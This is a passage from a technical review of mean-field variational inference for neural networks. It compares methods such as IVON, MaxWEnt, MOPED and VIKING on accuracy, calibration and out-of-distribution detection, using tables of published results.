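| Mean-only with temperature scaling | 1 | 77.2% | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| Average of 2 samples | 2 | 76.4% | 0.91 | 0.012 |
| Average of 4 samples | 4 | 76.9% | 0.89 | 0.016 |
| Variance propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Average of 64 samples | about 64 | 77.5% | 0.87 | 0.022 |

With two or four samples, the averaged prediction is less accurate than the prediction from the means alone. Each sampled network is a noisy version of the mean network and makes more mistakes. A few samples are not enough to average these mistakes out, so the variances improve accuracy only with more samples.

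The ECE is lowest with two samples and then rises, which again suggests that the 64-sample prediction is somewhat underconfident. As samples are added, accuracy goes up and confidence tends to fall, because the top probability of an average is at most the average of the top probabilities. If the two-sample prediction were still overconfident overall, both changes would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would fall.

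Temperature scaling the means gives a lower ECE than 64 samples and needs only one pass per image. On this network, a point estimate can therefore get most of the calibration gain that the variances provide. The result was similar for a vision transformer with 1.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling lowered the mean-only ECE from 0.069 to 0.011, and four samples lowered it to 0.012 with a higher NLL.

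A larger vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, is the exception. Four samples gave an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.028 for temperature scaling. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the share of images a classifier can answer if it may decline the rest but must keep its error rate below 1% on those it answers. This share was 52.8% for the means, 51.9% after temperature scaling and 56.0% with four samples. Using one temperature for all images can do little to improve this separation, so the variances must have added information about individual images. On ImageNet, sampling did not increase the share, which was 23.7% for the means and 23.0% with four samples.

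Variance propagation, the method that Wieczorek and colleagues propose, replaces sampling with means and variances passed from layer to layer, as Schmitt and Roth did in training, but applies this to a finished posterior. In a linear layer with input mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\Sigma_x$, each product of a weight and an input has the variance

$$(\sigma^2+\mu^2)\,\Sigma_x+\sigma^2\mu_x^2 ,$$

and the layer adds these up as if they were independent. At activation functions, the method computes the mean output over the whole Gaussian instead of the output at the mean. It also multiplies the variances at several layers by factors fitted on held-out images. It had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all three image datasets: 0.86 against 0.88, 0.42 against 0.47, and 0.56 against 0.58.

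An earlier method, which approximates every layer as linear, leaves the means unchanged until the last layer. With the same posteriors, it did about as well as temperature scaling. Variance propagation's advantage therefore seems to depend on letting the noise shift the activations inside the network. The fitted factors also contribute, since accuracy and ranking were worse on average without them. Variance propagation still stores two numbers per weight and uses roughly twice the memory during a pass.

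### Comparison with other methods on CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues compared several Bayesian methods on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The out-of-distribution images came from SVHN, which contains house numbers, and Flowers102, which contains 102 kinds of flower.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
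| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| IVON, mean-only | 92.5% | 0.256 | 0.034 | – | – |
| IVON, averaged | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | – | – |
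| Five IVON posteriors | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 | – | – |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON train the same kind of posterior on the same objective, and here they also started from the same variances. But Bayes by Backprop did no better than SGD on NLL and did worse on accuracy and ECE. Treating the weights as independent therefore cannot fully explain its poor results, which come at least partly from the optimiser.

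The deep ensemble has better accuracy and NLL than a single IVON posterior. It needs five training runs but only five passes per image, so it uses less total compute than IVON with 64 samples once the classifier has processed enough images. Averaging over five separately trained IVON posteriors gives the best accuracy and NLL but a higher ECE than one posterior, which underconfidence from the additional averaging would also explain.

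### Unfamiliar images and the missing mean-only result

IVON's AUROC is higher than SGD's by 0.025 on SVHN and 0.027 on Flowers102. SWAG, which adds its Gaussian to an ordinary training run, matches IVON to within the variation between runs, so a gain of this size does not require training on the ELBO. On SVHN, Bayes by Backprop has a slightly higher AUROC than SGD but does worse at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, where it also accepts 24.5% of SVHN images, compared with 20.7% for SGD and 17.4% for IVON.

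Shen and colleagues report no mean-only result for OOD detection, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the means from that of the variances. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025) do report mean-only results in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, where they propose a competing optimiser and use IVON as a baseline, with three runs per method. Each cell again gives the results for SGD, mean-only IVON and the 64-sample IVON average.

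| Training set, network and OOD images | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet; EMNIST | 89.6 / 90.7 / 91.1 | 0.293 / 0.267 / 0.258 | 0.022 / 0.018 / 0.013 | 0.767 / 0.787 / 0.804 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20; SVHN | 90.9 / 89.2 / 89.9 | 0.308 / 0.358 / 0.317 | 0.039 / 0.045 / 0.028 | 0.864 / 0.830 / 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121; TinyImageNet | 64.9 / 59.9 / 60.7 | 1.334 / 1.521 / 1.458 | 0.096 / 0.092 / 0.071 | 0.720 / 0.702 / 0.702 |

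Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. Averaging raises the AUROC by 0.017, 0.006 and 0, which is less than the standard deviation between runs in each case (0.030, 0.014 and 0.008). In these experiments, the variances contribute little or nothing measurable to OOD detection. Most of the difference between IVON and SGD comes from the means, and IVON does worse than SGD on both CIFAR datasets.

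On familiar images, averaging improves accuracy, NLL and ECE on all three datasets, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' results about the variances. The results for the means disagree with theirs. The means beat SGD only on Fashion-MNIST, the one dataset on which Singh and colleagues tuned their settings extensively. On the other two, Singh and colleagues used the published settings, and the means were 1.7 and 5.0 points less accurate than SGD.

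For the ResNet-20, both groups found nearly the same SVHN score for SGD (0.867 and 0.864) but very different scores for IVON (0.892 and 0.836). On CIFAR-100, even SGD was almost six points less accurate than in the original experiments, so the training setups must have differed. Shen and colleagues observe that IVON benefits more than SGD from long training and large minibatches, so a difference in either could have hurt IVON more.

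Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, compared IVON with Bayes by Backprop and HMC on a two-class problem using telescope images. IVON's calibration error, measured on the predictive entropy, was 8.4, against 12.8 for Bayes by Backprop and 14.8 for HMC. The IVON and Bayes by Backprop figures varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Training took 25 minutes with IVON, 40 minutes with Bayes by Backprop and seven days with HMC.

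IVON could distinguish photographs of ordinary optical galaxies from the training images, but it was less reliable than Bayes by Backprop at flagging radio galaxies from a different telescope. Mohan and Scaife call these radio galaxies near-OOD, but they are shifted images of the training classes, so there is less reason to flag them if the network still classifies them correctly. IVON gave its best results with a cold posterior, where $\lambda$ was ten times the number of training images.

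### Sensitivity to the initial curvature

The initial value $h_0$, which determines how much noise training starts with, needs the most care of all the settings. Shen and colleagues varied it for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The second column follows from the formula for $\sigma$.

| $h_0$ | Initial standard deviation | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
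| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 92.6% | 0.233 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

In the first row, the noise prevented the network from learning anything. It gives every class a probability of about 0.1 and has the best ECE in the table. In the last row, the ECE is close to that of the mean-only prediction at the standard setting, so the variances are probably too small to matter.

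The starting value has a lasting effect because the running average of the curvature changes so slowly. With minibatches of 50 images, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 take 200,000 steps, after which about 13.5% of the starting value remains at $\beta_2=0.99999$. With $h_0=0.5$, even a weight whose curvature estimates average to zero ends with $h\approx0.068$ and a standard deviation of about 0.017. Maximizing the ELBO would give that weight the prior's standard deviation of 0.32. The remaining share of the starting value may also explain why IVON's variances are nearly identical across weights.

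The leftover curvature acts much like a cold posterior. With a smaller $h_0$, less of it remains, the variances can grow larger, and the ECE is worse. The good calibration at $h_0=0.5$ may therefore depend partly on variances that never reached the optimum of the ELBO. However, Shen and colleagues tuned their settings only on this network and dataset and reused them unchanged for the other CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks. Averaging still lowered the ECE in all but one of those cases.

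### Batch normalisation and very small problems

Shen and colleagues also found that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets that rescales each unit's output by its mean and variance over the minibatch. Their ImageNet network instead used filter response normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the minibatch. They leave the cause open, but it may be the average statistics that batch normalisation stores during training and uses at test time. Under IVON, these statistics come from many differently perturbed networks and may fit neither the mean weights nor any single sample of the weights.

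In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) compared IVON with their own inference method on a task very different from image classification: one-dimensional regression with 200 data points and a network of 83 weights. Only 26 of the 160 IVON settings they tried fitted the training data reasonably well. With the setting they selected, training diverged on 14 of 20 newly generated datasets, while their method never diverged.

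Herbrich and colleagues skipped some of the usual precautions in this test. They tried values of $\beta_2$ up to 0.9999, which Shen and colleagues warn can make training unstable, and did not vary $h_0$. They also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, as its predecessors do to estimate curvature, so their implementation may have differed from the original. Small datasets are also difficult for IVON because the weight noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda=200$, $\delta=0.1$ and little measured curvature, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, nearly half the typical size of the weights in that network. It would fall to 0.014 with 50,000 training images and the same curvature and decay. Shen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ when fine-tuning on very small datasets, which stabilises training but makes the posterior cold.

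## Holding the means and changing the variances

IVON's means come from training with weight noise, so even its mean-only prediction differs from an ordinary point estimate. A more direct way to test the variances is to keep a trained network's weights as the means and change only the variances around them. Kristiadi and colleagues did this with a Laplace approximation. Few experiments do it with variances learned on a variational objective, and several that appear to do so also change the means.

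### Variances as wide as the data allow

De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, freeze the means at the weights of a trained network and learn the variances by minimising

$$\mathbb E_q[\bar L(w)]-\lambda H(q),\qquad H(q)=\tfrac12\sum_j\ln\sigma_j^2+\text{constant}.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average training loss and $H$ is the entropy of the weight distribution, a measure of its spread. The method, MaxWEnt, searches for the widest distribution whose samples still fit the training data.

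This is the ELBO with a flat prior. Under the second-order expansion used for Bayes by Backprop, the best variance is $\sigma_j^2=\lambda/h_j$, which equals the earlier $1/(Nh_j+\tau)$ when $\lambda=1/N$ and $\tau=0$. Raising $\lambda$ from $1/N$ to $10/N$ makes every variance ten times as large, which is the opposite of cooling. Without a prior to limit it, the variance of a weight with no effect on the training loss can grow indefinitely. In ordinary mean-field training, a flat prior would also remove the L2 penalty on the means, but that doesn't matter here because the means are frozen.

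In linear regression, the curvature $h_j$ is proportional to the mean square of feature $j$ over the training set. Suppose one feature has a typical size of 1 and another 0.1, and their weights get variances of 0.01 and 1. The predictive variance is then 0.02 for a familiar input with feature values 1 and 0.1, and 1.01 for an unfamiliar input with values 1 and 1. The weights on features that were weak in training therefore raise the predictive variance when those features are strong, which makes such inputs detectable.

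Independent variances miss unfamiliar combinations of features that always rose and fell together in training, as in the earlier regression example with two weights. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore try a second version, which rotates each layer's inputs to their principal directions and gives each rotated weight its own variance. For linear regression, they prove that this version has at least as much entropy as the first at the same average training loss. The rotation correlates the original weights, so the posterior is no longer mean-field.

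### Frozen and learned means

De Mathelin and colleagues compared frozen and learned means in an ablation on eight standard regression datasets. They ordered each dataset along the main direction of variation in its inputs. For extrapolation, they trained on the middle half and treated the two outer quarters as OOD, and for interpolation they did the reverse. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and predicted a mean and a standard deviation. All six versions used Gaussian weight noise and the ELBO, with the KL term multiplied by ten times the number of training points per weight. Each cell gives extrapolation first, then interpolation.

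| Means and noise | Prior variance | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Validation NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, independent | 0.1 | 0.659 / 0.450 | 0.698 / 0.950 | −0.318 / −0.169 |
| Learned, independent | $10^{10}$ | 0.692 / 0.556 | 0.639 / 0.897 | −0.100 / 0.633 |
| Frozen, independent | 0.1 | 0.761 / 0.524 | 0.594 / 0.895 | −0.638 / −0.359 |
| Frozen, independent | $10^{10}$ | 0.775 / 0.559 | 0.576 / 0.852 | −0.623 / −0.342 |
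| Frozen, correlated | 0.1 | 0.795 / 0.656 | 0.503 / 0.765 | −0.649 / −0.409 |
| Frozen, correlated | $10^{10}$ | 0.843 / 0.783 | 0.407 / 0.535 | −0.620 / −0.371 |

(NLL can be negative in regression because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.)

The third and fourth rows test a mean-field posterior cleanly because they share the same means and differ only in how far the variances can spread. Widening the prior raises the AUROC by 0.014 and 0.035 and worsens the NLL by about 0.015. The effect is in the expected direction but small, and an AUROC of 0.559 is barely better than chance. The largest improvement in the table, a fall in the false positive rate from 0.765 to 0.535, requires correlated weights.

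The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the variances, because with learned means the narrow prior also pulls the means towards zero and the wide one removes that pull. This probably explains why the interpolation NLL rises from −0.169 to 0.633 with learned means but hardly changes with frozen ones. The frozen versions also centre the prior on the trained weights instead of on zero, so comparing them with the learned versions changes two things at once.

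In their main regression experiment, de Mathelin and colleagues gave variances to each of five separately trained networks. The plain ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.759 in extrapolation and 0.676 in interpolation. Independent variances raised these scores to 0.859 and 0.714, and correlated variances raised them to 0.927 and 0.873. This experiment also comes close to isolating the effect of the variances, and independent variances helped more here, at least in extrapolation. Each experiment ran only once per dataset. A single MaxWEnt network with independent variances scored 0.776 in extrapolation and 0.590 in interpolation, little better overall than ordinary mean-field training, which scored 0.789 and 0.507.

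### Traffic cameras and unseen classes

In a similar experiment, a small network predicted the number of vehicles in traffic camera images from the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for images from new cameras, images in which a large vehicle hides part of the scene, and images taken later on a day when rain reached the lens. All methods use five networks.

| Method | New cameras | Large vehicle | Rain |
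|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.521 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Ordinary mean-field | 0.535 | 0.640 | 0.802 |
| MaxWEnt, independent | 0.585 | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| MaxWEnt, correlated | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.867 |

Independent variances again improve slightly on the ensemble. On new cameras, the gain of 0.064 is about one standard deviation over three runs. Most of the information that separates the new cameras must lie in combinations of features, which independent variances cannot use.

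De Mathelin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ with the means frozen, using a single network with correlated variances. Raising $\lambda$ by a factor of 1,000 increased the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.97 on new cameras, from 0.74 to 0.89 on large vehicles and from 0.80 to 0.87 on rain, while the validation NLL rose by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising $\lambda$ another tenfold made training unstable, and the AUROCs fell to 0.61, 0.78 and 0.82. Choosing $\lambda$ by validation NLL would have led to that last setting on all three tasks and missed most of the improvement in detection.

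For image classification, the paper used OpenOOD, a benchmark with more than thirty competing methods. MaxWEnt with independent variances started from a trained network, learned variances over 20 passes through the data and averaged 10 samples. A single network came second on near-OOD images, eighth on far-OOD images and third when the unfamiliar images came from classes left out of training. Among methods that work on an already trained network, it came first on near-OOD images, ahead of temperature scaling and of using the highest class probability as the score. The variances therefore improved near-OOD detection over a point estimate, though the ranks do not show by how much.

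### The price on familiar data

In linear regression, every weight in MaxWEnt adds the same amount to the average training loss, because $\sigma_j^2$ is inversely proportional to the curvature it multiplies. The total increase in loss therefore grows with the number of weights, even if most of them have little effect on the prediction.

The regression networks also did worse on familiar test data. The plain ensemble's average NLL was −0.69 for networks trained on the middle of the data and −0.45 for those trained on the outer parts. Independent variances raised these to −0.41 and −0.23, and correlated variances to −0.04 and −0.06. Calibration error hardly changed. The intervals meant to contain 95% of the outcomes became, on average, more than 50 times as wide as the ensemble's. They contained about 80% of the outcomes, compared with just over 60% for the ensemble.

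De Mathelin and colleagues limit the damage by clipping the weight noise after training, at a level chosen on validation data. With correlated variances, this brought the NLL back to −0.71 and −0.45, about the same as the ensemble's. They recommend using the full noise to detect OOD inputs and the clipped noise to predict on the rest, which takes two rounds of sampling per image. The recommendation agrees with Odgers and colleagues' finding that, for linear models, the best temperature was always higher for OOD inputs than for familiar ones.

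### Rescaling the variances after training

Another way to hold the means fixed is to adjust the variances on held-out data after training. The variance propagation method of Wieczorek and colleagues does this with IVON posteriors, using fitted factors to rescale the variance of the activations without changing the means or variances of the weights. The table averages the results over six tasks, three with image classifiers and three with models that answer questions or judge statements about images. The linear method is the earlier one that keeps the activations at their mean-only values until the last layer. The last column is the share of cases a model can answer with an error rate below 1%.

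| Propagation | Fitted factors | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 78.4% | 1.37 | 0.052 | 25.9% |
| Linear | One, at the output | 78.4% | 1.35 | 0.028 | 25.7% |
| Linear | One per layer | 78.4% | 1.35 | 0.029 | 26.8% |
| Full | None | 78.4% | 1.36 | 0.041 | 27.3% |
| Full | One, at the output | 78.3% | 1.35 | 0.022 | 26.4% |
| Full | One per layer | 78.8% | 1.33 | 0.022 | 28.7% |

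In the table's cleanest comparison, between the first two rows, applying a single factor at the output nearly halves the ECE and slightly lowers the NLL, but leaves accuracy and the share answered about the same. So the overall size of the variance strongly affects calibration but has little effect on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the full method, the variances shift the activations, so per-layer factors can change the predicted labels even though the weight means stay fixed. This would explain the small gain in accuracy. Compared with a single factor, per-layer factors improve the NLL and the share answered but hardly change the ECE.

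The fitted factors do not show whether IVON's own variances were too small or too large, because the factors also correct errors in the propagation. The factor at the output was above 100 on one task and below 0.1 on another. The posteriors were also cold before any factors were applied. Wieczorek and colleagues set IVON's $\lambda$ to about 70 and 100 times the number of training images for the two vision transformers trained on CIFAR images. They did not test OOD detection.

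### Starting from a trained network

An older method, MOPED, also builds a mean-field posterior around a trained network, but then continues to train the means. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019) centres each weight's prior on its trained value, with a variance of 1, and starts the posterior mean at the same value. In the version for large networks, the posterior's initial standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the weight's size, so a weight of 0.05 might start with a standard deviation of 0.005.

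| Network and dataset | Point estimate | Ordinary mean-field | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 92.1% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| ResNet-101, UCF-101 (video) | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |

Ordinary mean-field training did worse than the point estimate on images and failed completely on video. Starting from a trained network, as MOPED does, removed the whole deficit, so the difficulty was mostly in finding good means. However, MOPED changes the prior, the initial means and the initial variances together, and Krishnan and colleagues report no predictions made with the means alone, so their results do not show what the variances contributed.

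The final variances may also depend more on their starting values than on the ELBO. At a standard deviation of 0.005 and a prior variance of 1, each weight adds about 4.8 to the KL term. If all of the ResNet-56's roughly 857,000 weights kept that standard deviation, the total would be about 4.1 million. Perfect predictions on CIFAR-10 would add at most about 115,000 to the ELBO, so such a posterior would be very far from the best ELBO however well it predicted.

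The paper reports no scores comparing MOPED with ordinary mean-field training on OOD inputs. Its histograms show that a MOPED network trained on CIFAR-10 makes more uncertain predictions on house numbers and TinyImageNet pictures than on CIFAR-10 test images. The paper also plots accuracy against confidence for networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mix of digits and letters. MOPED did better in this test than Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

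A test on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy does include ordinary mean-field training. Discarding the half of the scans with each method's most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.7% for MOPED, from 84.3% to 88.1% for ordinary mean-field training and from 84.2% to 86.1% for the point estimate. MOPED's uncertainty was thus a much better guide to its likely errors, but its means had changed as well as its variances.

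### Lighter and heavier tails

A mean-field posterior can be non-Gaussian. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends IVON to a family of distributions with a shape parameter $q$. At $q=1$ the noise is Gaussian. Below 1, no sample can fall beyond a certain distance from the mean. Above 1, the noise follows a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often. These distributions require replacing the KL divergence in the objective, because it is infinite whenever the posterior puts weight where the prior has none. The new optimiser changes only the few lines of IVON that draw the noise and set the constants for converting between noise and curvature.

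The mean-field version gives each weight its own one-dimensional distribution, so a Student-t has finite variance when $q$ is below $5/3$. A joint Student-t over the 272,000 weights of a ResNet-20 would have finite variance only when $q$ is below about 1.000007, which leaves almost no room to adjust the tails.

Sklaviadis and colleagues compared their optimisers with SGD and IVON on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Learning the variances generally beat both SGD and a baseline that trained only the means under added noise. On MNIST, heavy-tailed noise gave the highest accuracy and bounded noise gave the best calibration. On the two CIFAR datasets, the untuned mean-field version was competitive with a well-tuned IVON.

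Each network trains under its own kind of noise, so the comparison changes the means as well as the tails. Sklaviadis and colleagues show this in a logistic regression on credit data, where bounded noise lets the means settle much closer to the most probable weights than Gaussian noise does. A clean test would replace the noise after training and keep the means and variances fixed.

Such a replacement would probably change little in a wide layer. A logit is the sum of many independent noisy terms, so it is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of each term. Excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, is 2 for a Student-t with seven degrees of freedom but only 0.004 for a sum of 512 equal terms of this kind.

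### Which weights need a variance

Giving variances to only some of the layers saves memory and can leave most of the means unchanged. *Variational Visible Layers* (Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury, 2025), a study of medical images, uses a mean-field posterior for the first layer, the last layer or both. It either trains the network this way from the start or converts a trained network, with the remaining layers frozen or trainable. Even when the remaining layers are frozen, the means of the converted layers continue to train, so the comparison at best nearly isolates the effect of the variances.

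Abboud and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-18 on two classification datasets, and all of them, including a point estimate and a fully variational network, had about the same accuracy. They also measured how well uncertainty identified misclassified images among ordinary and corrupted test images. On skin lesions, with about 7,000 training images, the fully variational network did best, along with frozen networks that had variances in the first layer or in both the first and last layers. On about 78,000 chest X-rays, networks with variances in only the last layer or in a sparse selection of weights were also among the best. The point estimate was among the best on NLL for the skin images, so better error detection did not come with better probabilities there.

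In one segmentation task, outlining skin lesions, using variances throughout the network reduced the overlap between predicted and true outlines to 0.76, compared with about 0.84 for all other methods. This fully variational network was still the best at detecting its own failures, but the other networks did not make some of those failures.

The small versions also have a much weaker KL term, because Abboud and colleagues multiply it by the share of the network's parameters that are variational. The first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 9,408 of about 11.2 million weights, so the factor is roughly 0.001 if only that layer is variational. By the earlier tempering formula, 7,000 training images then count as about 7 million in setting the variances. The advantage over full mean-field training may therefore come partly from a colder posterior and not only from the choice of layers.

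### Does every weight need its own variance?

For calibration, one good noise level shared by all weights may be enough. IVON's variances were nearly identical across weights and still lowered the ECE, and in Trippe and Turner's regressions a fixed noise level did about as well as learned variances.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to rank when every last-layer weight has the same variance. The variance of a logit then depends only on the length of the feature vector, so weights on features that were weak in training can no longer be used to detect these inputs.

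Keeping those detectors does not require a separate number for every weight, however. For fully connected networks trained on squared error, de Mathelin and colleagues derive that the best variance for the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$ has the form

$$\sigma_{jk}^2=\frac{r_j}{b\,a_k^2},$$

where $b$ is the number of units per layer, $a_k^2$ is the mean squared activation of unit $k$ on the training data, and $r_j$ depends only on the receiving unit. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need 2,000 numbers for its variances instead of a million. The derivation assumes that the activation function preserves the order of certain averages, and $a_k$ and $r_j$ themselves depend on the solution, so the formula describes the variances without giving a shortcut for computing them.

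In a small two-class network trained with MaxWEnt, units with higher activations had outgoing weights with lower average standard deviations, in all three hidden layers. In an ordinary mean-field network, this pattern was clear only in the first layer, and the deeper layers had smaller variances overall. The prior limits how large those variances can grow, and the experimenters chose its KL factor by validation NLL, which favors narrow distributions.

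## Beyond independent variances: VIKING and training without a KL term

In de Mathelin and colleagues' experiments, the largest gains in OOD detection came from correlated weight noise, which a mean-field posterior rules out. The independence assumption may therefore be what limits mean-field classifiers. Two methods from 2025 drop this assumption. VIKING uses just two variances, one for directions in weight space that affect the training loss and one for directions that do not. Implicit Bias VI removes the KL term, so gradient descent determines where variance remains.

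### Directions that do not affect the training loss

Many weight settings give exactly the same network. If a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, doubling the first and halving the second changes no output. Such weights have correlated errors, because one can be too high without harm if the other is too low. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) builds its posterior on this observation.

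Let $J$ be a matrix with one row per training image, containing the gradient of that image's loss with respect to all $D$ weights. A small step $u$ in weight space changes the losses by $Ju$. The steps with $Ju=0$ form the kernel of $J$, and to first order they leave every training loss unchanged. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the kernel, the posterior covariance is

$$\Sigma=\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\,P+\sigma_{\text{im}}^2\,(I-P).$$

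The variance is $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ within the kernel and $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$ in directions orthogonal to it. For a ResNet with 272,378 weights trained on 50,000 images, the kernel has at least 222,378 dimensions, so most directions have variance $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$.

Unlike a mean-field posterior, VIKING's posterior can match the exact one in the earlier two-weight regression example, by setting $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2=1/21$ along the data and $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2=1$ at right angles to it. If the data determined several directions with different precision, a single $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$ could not match the variance in every direction.

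In a deep network, a step in the kernel can still change the prediction. The loss on an image depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the step can move probability between the wrong classes. Larger steps can also change the loss, because the gradients change along the way.

### Projecting the noise

To draw a weight setting, VIKING starts with standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and splits it into two parts:

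$$\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}=\varepsilon-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{im}}=\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}.$$

It then scales each part and adds both to the means: $w=\mu+\sigma_{\text{ker}}\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}+\sigma_{\text{im}}\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$. In the two-weight example, the noise $(1.5,\,0.5)$ splits into $(0.5,-0.5)$ in the kernel and $(1,1)$ along the data. After scaling, the total is about $(0.72,-0.28)$. The difference between the weights changes by 1, as it would with the original noise, but their sum changes by 0.44 instead of 2.

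For a whole dataset, $JJ^\top$ has as many rows and columns as there are training images, so VIKING projects the noise one minibatch at a time. The means also move during training, which changes the kernel. Before each projection, VIKING therefore mixes the old noise with fresh noise $\eta$:

$$\varepsilon^{(t)}=P^{(t)}\left(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\varepsilon^{(t-1)}+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\eta^{(t)}\right).$$

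With $\gamma=0.5$, the setting Fadel and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, about half of the noise variance is fresh at every step. During training, the noise therefore only approximately preserves predictions on images outside the current minibatch. On Fashion-MNIST, using no fresh noise gave the highest training accuracy but worse test accuracy.

Each projection uses ten iterations of a linear solver, and each iteration needs a backward pass, whereas ordinary training needs one backward pass per step. Drawing new samples after training requires the training images. The user can avoid this by storing sampled weights, but storing 20 samples, the number used for testing, takes as much memory as 20 networks.

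### VIKING, IVON and a MAP estimate on familiar images

Fadel and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a small ResNet on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Each cell lists the results for the MAP estimate, IVON and VIKING, in that order, averaged over three runs. The last column is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

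| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 / 98.9 / 99.1 | 0.070 / 0.043 / 0.055 | 0.247 / 0.077 / 0.096 | +1.0 / +0.1 / +0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3 / 89.7 / 90.0 | 0.410 / 0.335 / 0.332 | 0.153 / 0.073 / 0.075 | +5.9 / +2.9 / +2.8 |
| SVHN | 94.7 / 94.3 / 96.0 | 0.201 / 0.302 / 0.177 | 0.055 / 0.082 / 0.028 | +1.6 / −5.5 / +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 / 83.5 / 87.7 | 0.536 / 0.817 / 0.407 | 0.075 / 0.086 / 0.041 | +4.5 / −7.2 / +1.6 |
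| Imagenette | 85.2 / 87.6 / 88.7 | 0.481 / 0.656 / 0.403 | 0.084 / 0.069 / 0.077 | +3.1 / −2.7 / +1.9 |

VIKING is the most accurate on all five datasets and has the best NLL on four. IVON has the best NLL and ECE on MNIST, is level with VIKING on Fashion-MNIST and has a slightly lower ECE on Imagenette. The MAP estimate has better NLL and ECE than IVON on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and better NLL on Imagenette.

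The MNIST calibration errors cannot be standard ECEs. In any bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the error rate plus the average shortfall of confidence from 1. For the MAP estimate these are 0.014 and 0.004, so its ECE could not exceed 0.018, but the table lists 0.247. The last column, which does not depend on how the experimenters computed ECE, shows that IVON is underconfident on the three datasets with larger networks, while the MAP estimate and VIKING are overconfident on them.

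IVON probably did not get a fair test. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.008 with IVON on a ResNet of about the same size. Fadel and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for IVON and 72 for VIKING. IVON's best combination had the smallest minibatch, the most training and the highest learning rate they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one. That learning rate was 0.001, but they used 0.1 for IVON on Imagenette.

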